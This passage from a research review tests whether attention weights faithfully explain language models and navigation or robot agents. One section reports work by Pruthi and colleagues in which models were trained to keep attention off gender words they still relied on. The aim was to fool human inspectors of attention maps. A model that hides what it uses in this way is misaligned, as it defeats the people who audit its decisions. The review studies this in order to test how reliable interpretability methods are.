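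They then shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times, leaving everything else in the network unchanged. For many texts the output barely changed, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. The clearest exception was discharge summaries that the network had classified as diabetic, probably because a few words in them were decisive.

Finally, they searched for weights $\alpha'$ that differed as much as possible from the original weights $\alpha$ while leaving the output $\hat y$ almost unchanged:

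$$\max_{\alpha'}\ \text{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{c}|\hat y_c(\alpha') - \hat y_c(\alpha)| \le \epsilon$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. The sum covers the possible answers $c$, and $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification. The search often found weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the network's score was 0.01 both times. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

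Such alternatives are easy to find in a long text. The output of a two-class network can be described by a single number, while an average film review in this dataset has 179 words and therefore 178 weights that can vary freely. The alternatives also only need to produce nearly the same prediction, which is a weaker requirement than the identical weighted sums discussed earlier.

### The reply that attention can be one explanation among several

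Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A network computes attention with parameters trained jointly with the rest of the model. The search bypassed those parameters and set new weights for each text separately, so the network might never have produced such weights. They also argue that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

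This second argument works best for plausible explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that very different weights giving the same prediction would be a problem for people who want a faithful account of how a model reached its output. They proposed four tests to find out when this happens.

Their simplest test replaced the learned weights with equal weights. This made almost no difference on two news datasets, so they set those datasets aside, reasoning that attention cannot explain a decision that can be made without it. By this standard, the early route-following model of Mei and colleagues is also a doubtful case, since it was only about two percentage points more accurate than a version with equal weights.

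They also trained the same network from several random starting points to see how much the attention weights varied without interference. The weights were fairly stable for short film reviews but varied a lot for discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those summaries less surprising.

For a third test, they built a simple network that processed each word separately and forced it to combine the words using weights from elsewhere. If the weights identified useful words, they should help this network as well. The fourth test trained a complete second network, called an adversary, to match the original's predictions with different attention. Its training loss was

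$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original network. TVD is the difference in predictions from the constraint above, KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards different attention.

The table shows F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1. SST contains short film reviews and IMDb long ones.

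| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple, weights from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
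| Simple, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the recurrent network's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the recurrent network's weights were not arbitrary. The adversary's weights gave much worse results on three of the four datasets.

But the adversaries were often good classifiers. On IMDb, the adversary in the table had an F1 score of 0.905, even though its attention diverged from the original by an average of 0.615, close to the maximum. On the diabetes data, the score fell to 0.690 at a similar divergence. A trained network can therefore sometimes produce very different attention for a whole dataset without losing accuracy, which answers part of the objection to Jain and Wallace's search.

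The adversary's attention weights were a poor guide for the simple network, but they may still have accurately reflected the adversary's own computation. Its encoder may have moved information from the important words to the positions it attended to, where the simple network could not have used it. The test shows that ordinary training tends to put weight on informative words, which is encouraging for attention maps. It does not provide a way to tell from a single map whether a network has moved information to other positions.

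### Removing the items with the most weight

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether the weights correctly rank, by importance, the vectors that enter the attention layer. The test ignores any mixing the encoder has already done, so they consider it the lowest standard attention might be expected to meet.

They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and ran the classifier again. For example, removing the largest weight from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives (0, 0.6, 0.4). They used reviews and questions with five or ten possible labels, and compared removing the item with the largest weight to removing a random item.

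In a model that attended to sentences, removing the sentence with the largest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing the sentence it was compared with. When it changed them less, the two sentences usually had similar weights. But in 84 to 90 per cent of documents, neither removal changed the chosen label. Removing only the sentence with the largest weight changed the label in about 8 to 12 per cent.

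Serrano and Smith suggest this is partly because relevant information is spread through a document. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which can be enough to identify the topic. Route instructions usually state each turn only once, so removing the relevant segment should affect an agent more than removing one sentence affects a topic classifier.

They also removed items in order of attention weight until the label changed, then repeated this with a ranking based on gradients. A good ranking should need few removals. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered texts where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Models whose encoder mixed only neighbouring words fell between those without an encoder and those with a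 recurrent encoder covering the whole text, whose labels took more removals to change.

This fits the theory that attention weights are more trustworthy when each vector represents only its own part of the input, as in an agent that encodes each segment separately.

### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to keep their attention away from words they needed. If $I$ is the set of those words, the added penalty is

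$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in I}\alpha_i\Big)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 0.69 when half the attention falls on these words and 0.01 when one per cent does.

In one task, a recurrent model distinguished surgeons from other physicians using short biographies, which the researchers had selected so that gender was a useful clue. The model was 96.4 per cent accurate, compared with 93.3 per cent when they removed gender words such as "she" and "Mr.". It originally put 50.3 per cent of its attention on those words. A penalty for attending to them reduced this to 0.08 per cent, but accuracy stayed at 96.4 per cent.

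Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students the biographies with words highlighted by attention weight. The students thought gender had influenced 66 per cent of the original model's predictions and none of the penalised model's. They still rated the penalised model's highlighting fairly trustworthy, at 2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00 for the original model's.

The penalised recurrent models could pass information about the forbidden words to neighbouring vectors. When the researchers removed the remaining attention to pronouns in a gender-classification task, a recurrent model still got over 99 per cent of cases right. A model without an encoder fell to about 50 per cent, because it had compensated for the pronouns' small weights by making their vectors longer. In a test with film reviews, the penalty lowered a recurrent model's accuracy from 76.9 to 60.6 per cent, although BERT's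 accuracy did not fall.

Pruthi and colleagues also tested encoder-decoder models, which produce a sequence, a task closer to following an instruction. The models had to copy a sequence of up to 32 tokens, reverse it, or swap the tokens in each pair. The correct input token for every output is known, so we can check whether attention follows the right order. All figures below are percentages.

| Task | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary attention on the correct token | Equal-weights accuracy | Penalised accuracy | Penalised attention on the correct token |
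|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 99.9 | 98.8 | 93.8 | 92.9 | 0.02 |
| Reverse | 100.0 | 94.1 | 88.1 | 99.8 | 0.01 |
| Swap pairs | 100.0 | 94.5 | 97.8 | 99.8 | 0.03 |

The ordinary models' attention almost perfectly matched the order in which they used the input. The penalised models could reverse a sequence nearly as well with hardly any attention on the correct tokens. Some had shifted their attention by one or two positions and others put it all on the first encoder vector, depending on the random starting point.

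On an agent's attention map, a constant shift would preserve the order of the sub-goals but might always point to a neighbouring segment, while attention stuck on the first vector would show no order.

People do not normally train navigating agents to hide their attention, so the penalised models show only what is possible. The ordinary models are better evidence about normal training, but in all their tasks except English-to-German translation, input and output tokens correspond exactly. In translation, where the correspondence is looser, the ordinary model put only 20.6 per cent of its attention on the source words that an alignment program marked as correct. Navigation is probably closer to translation, since one segment can cover several moves and one move can complete several segments.

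### Whether to use saliency methods instead

Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that researchers should stop trying to defend attention as a measure of importance. A developer who wants to know which words mattered to a prediction can use saliency methods, which are designed for that purpose. One method deletes a word and measures the change in the output. Another multiplies the gradient by the word's vector, because the gradient alone measures sensitivity, and a model can be sensitive to an input that contributes little in a particular case. For example, if the output is $3x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 2$, the output is more sensitive to $x_1$, with gradients of 3 and 1, but $x_2$ contributes more, with products of 0.3 and 2.

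Saliency methods usually trace the whole computation from the input words to the output, so they account for mixing in the encoder. In a recurrent agent, they could also include the influence of a segment of the instruction that the agent stored in memory at an earlier step.

Bastings and Filippova recognise that saliency has limits. Deleting a word can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is strange rather than because the word mattered. A list of word scores also reveals little about how the words work together. They consider it legitimate to study what attention does inside a model. Their argument therefore concerns the causal claim about attention maps and leaves room for research on whether attention moves through an instruction in order.

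Attention weights cannot be negative, so a large weight does not show whether an item made the output more or less likely. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested for this problem in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. They removed or masked the item that each explanation ranked highest and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the expected direction. Raw attention did worst of the nine explanation methods they compared on six tasks, and multiplying attention by its gradient reduced the problem considerably. An agent might similarly put a large weight on "turn left" while turning right, because the words made the right turn less likely without preventing it.

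Attention also matters more for some tasks than for others. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) distinguished tasks that use a single text, tasks that use a pair of texts, and tasks that generate a new text. According to Bastings and Filippova, it found that random weights barely affect text classification, while equal weights seriously damage translation. The early results may therefore understate how much attention matters in models that have to use their input repeatedly. However, Bastings and Filippova also cite evidence that saliency methods recover word alignments better than attention does, even in translation.

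### Changing attention in large language models

Work from 2026 has found mismatches between attention and behaviour in large language models too.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines instructions not to use a particular word. In the difficult cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average of 1.1 per cent of the attention when the model failed and 1.2 per cent when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.6 per cent either way. An attention map would therefore have looked nearly the same whether or not the model obeyed. These figures are averages, so a few heads could still have differed.

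*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of intervention in a model's text and measured the attention each received in one layer. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour, and the only kind that had an effect received less. The attention comparison used only 36 matched cases, and interventions with more surprising wording received more attention. An unexpected phrase in a route instruction might likewise attract attention whatever the agent is doing.

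Neither of these comparisons changed the attention itself. In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, did so in four small language models with between 124 million and 3.2 billion parameters. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation relay information through a sentence, so that more attention to these tokens should help a model use distant context. They added a constant to the attention scores of these tokens before the softmax:

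$$A'(q,j) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B(j)\right)[q,j]$$

Here $B(j)$ is $\delta$ for the chosen tokens and 0 for all others. With $\delta = 2$, a chosen token's weight increases by a factor of about 7.4 relative to the other tokens, before any resulting changes in later layers. The measured increase in average attention was much smaller, between 16 and 24 per cent. In OPT-1.3B, for instance, average attention rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131.

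The results did not match the prediction. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, though only two runs support that result. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly reflects a model's computation rather than controlling it. They suggest that a token's importance lies in the information its vector already contains.

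This conclusion is stronger than the experiment can support. The increase in attention was confirmed only between tokens five positions apart, although many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90 tokens. The absolute change was also tiny, and applying the same bias to every head could have disturbed useful heads along with unimportant ones. The results are in percentage points of "degradation", which the methods section defines only as the decline of attention with distance, so it is unclear how directly they measure the models' predictions.

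Dangal and Shakya also use a retrieval test to argue that attention does not determine what a model can find in a text. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the correct name above three distractors in 84.0 per cent of trials, compared with 58.5 per cent for LLaMA-3.2-1B. Attention had also declined less in OPT-1.3B, by 81.7 per cent compared with 89.7 per cent. The model with the smaller decline therefore retrieved more, although Dangal and Shakya describe the result as the opposite of what the attention figures would predict. Only these two models scored clearly above chance, so the test is weak evidence in either direction.

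Other recent methods measure the effects of individual parts of a model. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, use pairs of inputs that call for different answers. They replace the output of a component, such as an attention head, with a mixture of its outputs for the two inputs:

$$\alpha_H\,\mathcal{F}_H(u) + (1-\alpha_H)\,h(s)$$

The first term is what the component $H$ would normally compute, and $h(s)$ is its output for the other input. An $\alpha_H$ of 1 leaves the component's output unchanged, and an $\alpha_H$ of 0 replaces it completely with $h(s)$. Training ranks the components so that keeping only the highest-ranked ones preserves the original answer as well as possible. The method leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with a score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

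Arora and colleagues note that gradients are fast to compute but can miss components that affect the output. This is a reason to use direct interventions to check the saliency methods that Bastings and Filippova recommend. For an agent, one could use two instructions that differ only in whether they say "turn left" or "turn right", and test whether the heads that seem to follow the current segment influence the turn.

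### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large amount of attention regardless of its meaning. In language models it is typically one of the first few tokens. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head's attention has to be distributed among the tokens even when none of them is useful to it. The first token tends to receive this attention because every later token can attend to it.

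Dangal and Shakya found the effect while measuring how attention declines with distance. At exactly 100 tokens, attention in LLaMA-3.2-1B jumped to about 3.7 times its level at five tokens, because their sampling method had landed on the first token of the text. They left that distance out of their analysis.

If the first token belongs to the instruction, a sink not only shifts the progress pointer towards the start but can also make the first segment look active throughout a route. Suppose an agent is carrying out the third of four segments, and half its attention is on the images. The rest is distributed as follows:

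| | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Segment 4 | Progress pointer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention without the sink | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.02 | |
| Share of the instruction without the sink | 10% | 20% | 60% | 10% | 0.57 |
| Attention with 0.30 on the sink | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.02 | |
| Share of the instruction with the sink | 64% | 8% | 24% | 4% | 0.23 |

With the sink included, the first segment appears to be the active one. If the sink's weight stayed the same, the first segment would have the largest share at every step, and the pointer could never rise above 0.4. The pointer could still rise as the agent made progress, so a plot of it might show the correct order even though a plot of the largest weights would not.

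Researchers can easily avoid this problem if they know where the attention sink is. Many models receive fixed text before the user's instruction, and that text may absorb the attention. Otherwise, researchers can leave out the first few tokens or plot contributions instead of weights. The sink's position depends on the model. With BERT, for example, counting the separator token as part of the instruction could make the last segment look active instead of the first.

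### Models that declare what they will read

Another approach is to have the model name the part of the text it needs and then restrict its attention to that part. Ho, Ahmad and colleagues did this in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (September 2026) with ordinary language models, using a special prompt and no additional training. Their system divides a long text into numbered passages of about 2,000 tokens. As the model writes out its reasoning, it can select the whole text, particular passages, or none of them, and the software blocks attention to the rest. The question, the model's own previous reasoning, and a short opening text that serves as an attention sink always remain visible.

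On 15 tasks with long texts, the method reduced the number of tokens that Gemma-4-31B attended to by 45.8 per cent, and the model's accuracy fell from 86.5 to 85.1 per cent. For Qwen-3.6-27B, the reduction was 19.6 per cent and accuracy fell from 84.9 to 82.8 per cent. Ho and colleagues also ran the same prompt without blocking anything, and found that the mask itself lowered accuracy by about two percentage points in each model. The models could therefore usually identify text they did not need.

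This gives a readable record of the order in which a model consulted its input. In one example, a model looks up the year a company was founded in passage 2, looks up the year it went public in passage 7, and then subtracts one from the other without consulting any passage. An attention map could suggest the same sequence, but here the software enforces it.

The record still has gaps, because Gemma wrote about 26 per cent of its tokens with the whole text visible, and any passage could have influenced those tokens. Naming a passage also does not prove that the model used it. The model processes the entire text before it starts to answer, so the vectors for visible tokens may already contain information from passages that the software later hides. Ho and colleagues raise this possibility after seeing a model try to label 50 reviews without opening any of them, though they found no evidence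 that it had used hidden text.

A navigating agent could declare its current segment in the same way, although mixing and memory could leave similar gaps in its record.

### From one decision to a sequence

Most of the tests from 2019 and 2020 concern a single decision about a whole text, so they cannot show whether attention follows an order. They can be adapted to agents, but the results would mean somewhat different things.

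An agent with four segments has far fewer possible sets of attention weights than a classifier with 179 words, but it only has to choose among a few directions, and many sets of weights can lead to the same choice. In the staircase example from the beginning, weights of (0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.7) would put the most attention on "wait" but still favour the staircase over the open door. The probability of taking the staircase would fall from 58 to 52 per cent. By Jain and Wallace's standard of 0.01, this would count as a different output, but the agent would make the same move if it always took the most likely one.

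Small effects also accumulate over a route. If changing the weights left each move the same 95 per cent of the time, and the moves were independent, a six-move route would stay the same only 74 per cent of the time. A test of one decision could therefore understate how much attention matters to the whole route.

Serrano and Smith's removal test is perhaps the easiest to extend. At every step, one could set each segment's weight to zero in turn, rescale the others, and record how much the probability of the agent's move changed. The results would form a grid with the same axes as an attention map, and comparing the two would show whether the segments with the most weight also had the most effect. To detect a segment that the agent had stored in memory, one would also have to remove it from earlier steps.

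This kind of test is more complicated for an agent because changing its attention can change its next move. After a different move, the agent will see different images from then on, which will affect its later attention, whereas a classifier's text stays the same. Returning the agent to its original route before each test would keep the steps comparable. Letting it continue would show how the change affected the rest of the route.

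## Tests that change what an agent sees or is told

In most experiments on acting agents, researchers change the images or the instruction rather than the attention weights. They then record how the agent's actions, and sometimes its attention, change. These experiments can show that an input affects the agent's actions. They are weaker evidence about attention, because changing an input can alter the attention weights and the action separately.

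### Progress hallucination

Hou and colleagues studied why navigating agents often fail to recover after leaving the correct route. They examined 100 failed runs of NaVIDA, Zhu and colleagues' R2R-CE agent, on 44 tasks in 10 unfamiliar buildings. At each step they calculated the progress pointer, which is the average position of attention in the instruction. They concluded that the agent mistakes images from the wrong part of the building for evidence of progress, so its attention moves to later segments too early. They call this progress hallucination.

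In one example, the instruction mentions a "tan couch", and the agent leaves the route because the description is ambiguous. It then passes through rooms that look similar to those on the route. Its attention advances from the second segment of the instruction to the fourth, "Wait outside the house", and it stops while still indoors.

Hou and colleagues compared the pointer with spatial progress, the share of the initial distance to the goal that the agent has covered:

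$$1 - \frac{d_t}{d_0}$$

Here $d_0$ is the distance at the start and $d_t$ is the distance at step $t$. An agent that began 10 metres from the goal and is now 4 metres away has a spatial progress of 0.6. When the pointer was 0.95 or higher, spatial progress averaged 0.797 in successful runs and 0.184 in failed ones. If an instruction has four segments, a pointer this high means that at least 85 per cent of the attention on it is on the last segment.

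Some of this gap follows from the definition of failure. On a 10-metre route, a stop counts as successful if the agent's spatial progress is at least 0.7 and as a failure if it is less. The more informative finding is that attention reached the end of the instruction in runs that were still so far from the goal, although Hou and colleagues do not report how many of the 100 runs did this.

In some of these runs, the attention may have been on the correct segment. An agent that carried out five of six segments and then walked a long way in the wrong direction would have little spatial progress, but the sixth segment would still be the correct one to attend to.

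To test whether the off-route images were responsible, the researchers replaced the agent's images from the previous ten decisions with plain grey ones, using only cases in which every replaced image came from off the route. They treated a run as off-route from the first of three consecutive steps more than one metre from the reference path. The pointer moved back towards the start of the instruction in over 91 per cent of cases.

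This figure includes any backward movement, and Hou and colleagues report no comparison with on-route images. If the pointer normally rises as an agent accumulates images, hiding any recent images might move it back, even ones that correctly showed progress. Repeating the test on successful runs would help show whether the off-route content caused the backward movement.

In a third experiment, they removed the earliest part of the image history at the moment the agent decided to stop. Removing 40 per cent of the history moved the pointer back by an average of 0.026 and turned 60 per cent of the stop decisions into movements. Removing the whole history moved the pointer back by 0.655 and turned every stop decision into a movement.

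The earliest images usually come from before the agent left the route, so deleting them removes mostly different evidence than the grey-image test does. Yet the pointer moved back in both tests. A simple explanation is that the agent judges its progress partly by how much history it has. With no history, its input resembles the input at the start of a route, so its attention should return to the early segments.

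### Why attention and action can change together

These results could occur because the attention weights determined the action, or because the agent estimated its progress from the images and this estimate affected its attention and its action separately. In the second case, removing images would change both the attention weights and the decision to stop, even if the weights had no effect on that decision.

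One could tell these explanations apart by combining the images from one condition with the attention weights from the other. The following table shows what each explanation predicts for a case in which removing the history makes the agent move on:

| Image history | Attention weights on the instruction | If attention determines the action | If the images affect the action separately |
|---|---|---|---|
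| Full | From the run with full history | Stop | Stop |
| Removed | From the run without history | Move | Move |
| Full | From the run without history | Move | Stop |
| Removed | From the run with full history | Stop | Move |

Hou and colleagues tested only the combinations in the top two rows, where the predictions are the same.

Their own figures give some reason to doubt that attention was the main cause. When they removed 40 per cent of the history, most of the stop decisions changed, but the pointer moved by only 0.026 on average. That is less than a tenth of the distance between neighbouring segments in a four-segment instruction, which is 0.33 on the pointer's scale. The pointer may still have moved further in some runs, and plotting each run's pointer shift against its change of action would help to settle this.

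One route from the same study fits the causal explanation better. The agent had to walk to an oven, turn left, walk to a lattice gate, turn right, enter an office and wait at a desk. It stopped too early, with its attention on the last segment. Removing 20 per cent of the history left the attention there, and the agent stopped again. Removing 80 per cent moved the attention to the lattice gate, and the agent found the gate and then the desk. Removing all of the history moved the attention back to the oven, and the agent wandered and stopped in the wrong place. The agent's behaviour matched its attention each time, but the images also changed.

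Getting the agent to move again was also much easier than getting it to the goal. Hou and colleagues let it continue from the 100 failed stops after removing some or all of the history. It recovered in 5 runs when they removed 20 per cent and in 28 when they removed all of it. In 40 runs, it recovered with at least one of the five amounts of removal they tried.

They turned this into a recovery method that leaves the navigating model unchanged. When the agent tries to stop, a small recurrent network estimates the chance of failure from the model's internal vectors over the whole run. If the estimate is too high, the system cancels the stop and removes part of the history. It learns how much to remove by using the network's assessment of the agent's next attempt to stop as feedback.

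The method raised NaVIDA's success rate on R2R-CE from 61.4 to 67.0 per cent. Cancelling suspicious stops without removing any history raised it to 63.3 per cent, so about a third of the improvement came from preventing the agent from stopping. Removing a random amount of history raised it to 64.7 per cent. The share of episodes in which the agent came within three metres of the goal at any point also rose, from 69.5 to 78.6 per cent, so some of the benefit may come from walking further.

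The recovery method never uses the progress pointer. Its success shows that the model's internal vectors contain information about failure and that shortening the history can help, but it does not show that moving attention back to an earlier segment caused the recovery. At most, the experiments suggest that attention follows the agent's estimate of its progress, and that this estimate can be wrong. An attention map from a failed run may therefore show fairly accurately which part of the instruction the agent was acting on, while being an unreliable guide to which sub-goals it had completed.

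### Agents without images or useful instructions

An agent may attend to "turn left at the couch" and turn left without recognising a couch. In *Are You Looking?*, Hu, Fried and colleagues (2019) tested how much R2R agents need images by training versions that received zeros instead of image features. These versions still received information about the directions they could move in.

Without its progress monitor, the self-monitoring agent had a success rate in unfamiliar buildings of 40.5 per cent with images and 39.7 per cent without. In familiar buildings, images raised the rate from 36.1 to 62.8 per cent. Speaker-Follower, another agent of the time, did better in unfamiliar buildings without images. Its best version without images reached 35.2 per cent, while both versions with images reached 29.0 per cent.

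Hu and colleagues suggest that the layout of the building often makes vision unnecessary. If the instruction is to turn left at the couch and there is only one place to turn left, the agent doesn't need to see the couch. Large attention weights on "couch" would then look like evidence that the agent was using the landmark, even if the word had no effect on its choice.

The agents without images were separate models, so their success does not show that the agents with images ignored the images. The two kinds also succeeded on partly different routes. Averaging the scores of a self-monitoring agent with images and one without raised success to 46.9 per cent, compared with 43.5 for two agents with images and 41.0 for two without. It would be useful to plot the attention of the agents without images. If their maps were just as diagonal, that would show that an agent can produce an orderly map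 without recognising the landmarks in its instruction.

*DERAIL* (2026) reports a different pattern in five models that control a robot arm from images and an instruction. On LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, the models normally succeeded in 94.2 to 98.5 per cent of episodes. When the researchers replaced every image with a single plain colour, no model succeeded in more than 1.9 per cent of episodes. When they kept the images but replaced every instruction with "remain still", the models still completed the original task in 19.3 to 60.3 per cent of episodes.

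Attention weights over "remain still" would still add up to one, although nothing in that instruction describes what the robot did. The models were presumably responding to the scene, which often shows what the task is in three of the four groups of LIBERO tasks. In the fourth group, all ten tasks share the same layout, and success with "remain still" fell to between 1.6 and 12.8 per cent. Instructions therefore mattered more when the images did not show which task to do.

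These figures are not directly comparable with those of Hu and colleagues, who trained their agents without images. The robot models had always received normal images, so they may have failed partly because blank images were unfamiliar. The grey images in the NaVIDA experiment raise the same problem.

Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, also found that manipulation models were resilient to extreme changes in their instructions, including text turned into nonsense. But navigation agents respond to some changes in wording. In *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023) tested individual skills, such as stopping, turning and moving towards a named object, by changing the instruction and measuring how the agent's predictions changed. They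 found that agents could use simple object descriptions, although biases from training still affected their behaviour. These tests are better evidence than an attention map that an agent is using a particular phrase, but they do not show whether the phrase's influence depends on its attention weight.

### Changing the instruction during a task

If an agent acts on the instruction it attends to, changing the instruction partway through a task should change its behaviour. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, tested this with π0 and π0.5, two models that control robot arms. Their main scene has two identical bowls, one on a stove and one on a cabinet. After the robot starts reaching for one bowl, the researchers tell it to fetch the other.

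The models followed the new instruction in all 80 trials when it came at the start, but in only 2 of 80 when it came 15 steps later. At that point the gripper was still 20 to 40 steps from closing on the first bowl. After a late change, the robot usually finished the old task or stalled.

Li and colleagues measured how much of the necessary change in movement the new instruction produced. Let $d^\star$ be the change that the new task requires, estimated from successful runs, and $\Delta$ the change that the model makes when it receives the new instruction instead of the old one. Their transmission ratio is

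$$\rho = \frac{\langle \Delta, d^\star \rangle}{\|d^\star\|^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if the model makes the whole change and 0 if it makes no change in the required direction. For example, if the task requires a change of (4, 0) and the model makes a change of (1, 2), the ratio is 4/16, or 0.25.

For π0.5, the ratio fell from 0.93 at the start to 0.42 at step 10 and 0.01 at step 20. Over the same steps, total attention from the action positions to the instruction stayed between 0.92 and 1.20 times its initial level in both models. In one run, "cabinet" was still the most attended word of the new instruction at step 30, with 89 per cent of its initial attention. But all 16 movements that the researchers sampled from the model at that step went towards the bowl on the stove, which is not the bowl an observer would have predicted from the attention weights.

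Li and colleagues propose that the cause lies in the training data. Each demonstration has a single instruction from start to finish, so once the arm is moving towards a bowl, the images show which task it is doing. A simple classifier given image features but not the instruction identified the task at step 10 with 96 per cent accuracy for π0 and 100 per cent for π0.5. They prove that when the state of the scene fully identifies the task, a model that ignores its instruction has the same training error as one that uses it.

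The proof shows only that training does not penalise a model for ignoring the instruction, not that every model will ignore it. But further tests support the explanation. In another set of tasks, π0.5 followed all 48 changes of destination made within the first 40 steps, when the robot was still fetching the same object and the images did not yet reveal where the object would go. Retraining π0.5 on examples of changed instructions raised its success rate after a late change from 1.2 to 87.5 per cent.

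Navigation datasets also usually keep the same instruction for a whole route, so navigating agents could develop similar neglect. It would probably be strongest where only one way forward looks sensible, such as halfway along a corridor, and weaker at a junction with several exits. A large attention weight on the current segment would then be a less trustworthy explanation in the corridor than at the junction.

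*DERAIL* also reports how attention to the image responds when the instruction changes. In OpenVLA-OFT, this attention could remain on the gripper and the old target after the researchers replaced only the instruction. Changing the instruction after 24 steps redistributed 46.1 per cent less attention in the main camera view, and 54.6 per cent less in the wrist view, than the same change at the start of the task. Both results concern attention to the image, so they do not show whether the model attended to the right words.

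The other measurement concerns π0.5, which has a language model followed by a separate action module that produces the movements. The researchers gave the model four different instructions for the same scene and measured how far apart the resulting internal vectors were, first as the gripper approached a wine bottle and again when it was close to the bottle. In the language model, the difference between the vectors for the named objects fell only slightly, from 0.782 to 0.740. At the end of the action module's computation, it fell from 0.737 to 0.141.

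The instruction therefore remained distinct in the language layers but had much less influence on the movements. An attention map over the instruction could look normal even if the information weakened later in the model. The detailed comparison uses two points on a single run, and a second run showed the same general pattern. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) also reports that π0.5 and another robot model, GR00T N1.7, keep information about the current target while the instruction tokens contribute relatively little to the action.

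### Changing attention to the whole instruction

Li and colleagues also changed the attention weights. After giving π0.5 a new instruction partway through a task, they made the same kind of adjustment as Dangal and Shakya, adding 2 or 5 to the attention scores between the action positions and the instruction tokens. When the instruction changed late in the task, π0.5 succeeded in 1.2 per cent of trials without the adjustment and at most 5.0 per cent (four of the 80 trials) with it. They conclude that a lack of attention to the new instruction did not cause the failures.

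This is strong evidence that more attention does not always give an instruction more control over the agent. But the instruction had already lost most of its influence, and the change applied to the whole instruction. So the result does not show what would happen with less attention on a segment that the agent was still using.

In *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026), researchers set the attention from π0.5's action module to the instruction tokens to zero and rescaled the other weights to add up to one. The instruction tokens normally had large weights, but removing this attention mostly made little difference to the model's success on LIBERO. The researchers suggest that the image tokens had already absorbed most of the information in the instruction.

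*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) supports this explanation for π0.5. The researchers replaced only the name of the requested object in the instruction and measured how much the vectors for each part of the image changed. The attention keys changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much on the two named objects as on parts of the image that contained neither object. In π0, the named objects showed less change than those other parts. At least in π0.5, a word in the instruction can therefore affect the action through the image tokens. LIBERO scenes alone can also reveal the task, which may be another reason removing attention to the instruction had so little effect.

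When an agent has only one route from instruction to action, blocking that route has a much larger effect. Li and colleagues retrained π0.5 with an extra token that learned to attend to the object named in the instruction, and they let the instruction affect the movements only through this token. This version succeeded in 95.0 per cent of trials after a late change of instruction, but in none when they hid the token from the action module at the moment of the change.

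They also trained a version whose action module could read the instruction's words directly. With the token switched off, this version still succeeded in 93.8 per cent of trials. When they combined the old words with a token for the new object, the robot went to the old bowl every time. Because the same kind of token was apparently unnecessary in this version but essential in the other, knowing where it attended would not have been enough to explain the robot's movements.

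### The missing experiment

To test the causal claim about an attention map directly, researchers would have to change only the attention weight on one segment of a longer instruction, leave the images and text as they were, and see whether the agent skips that sub-goal. For example, if an agent has to leave a bedroom, turn right and enter an office, they would remove the weight on "turn right" as it reaches the bedroom door. If the weight matters, the agent should miss the turn. No one appears to have published this experiment for an agent following a route.

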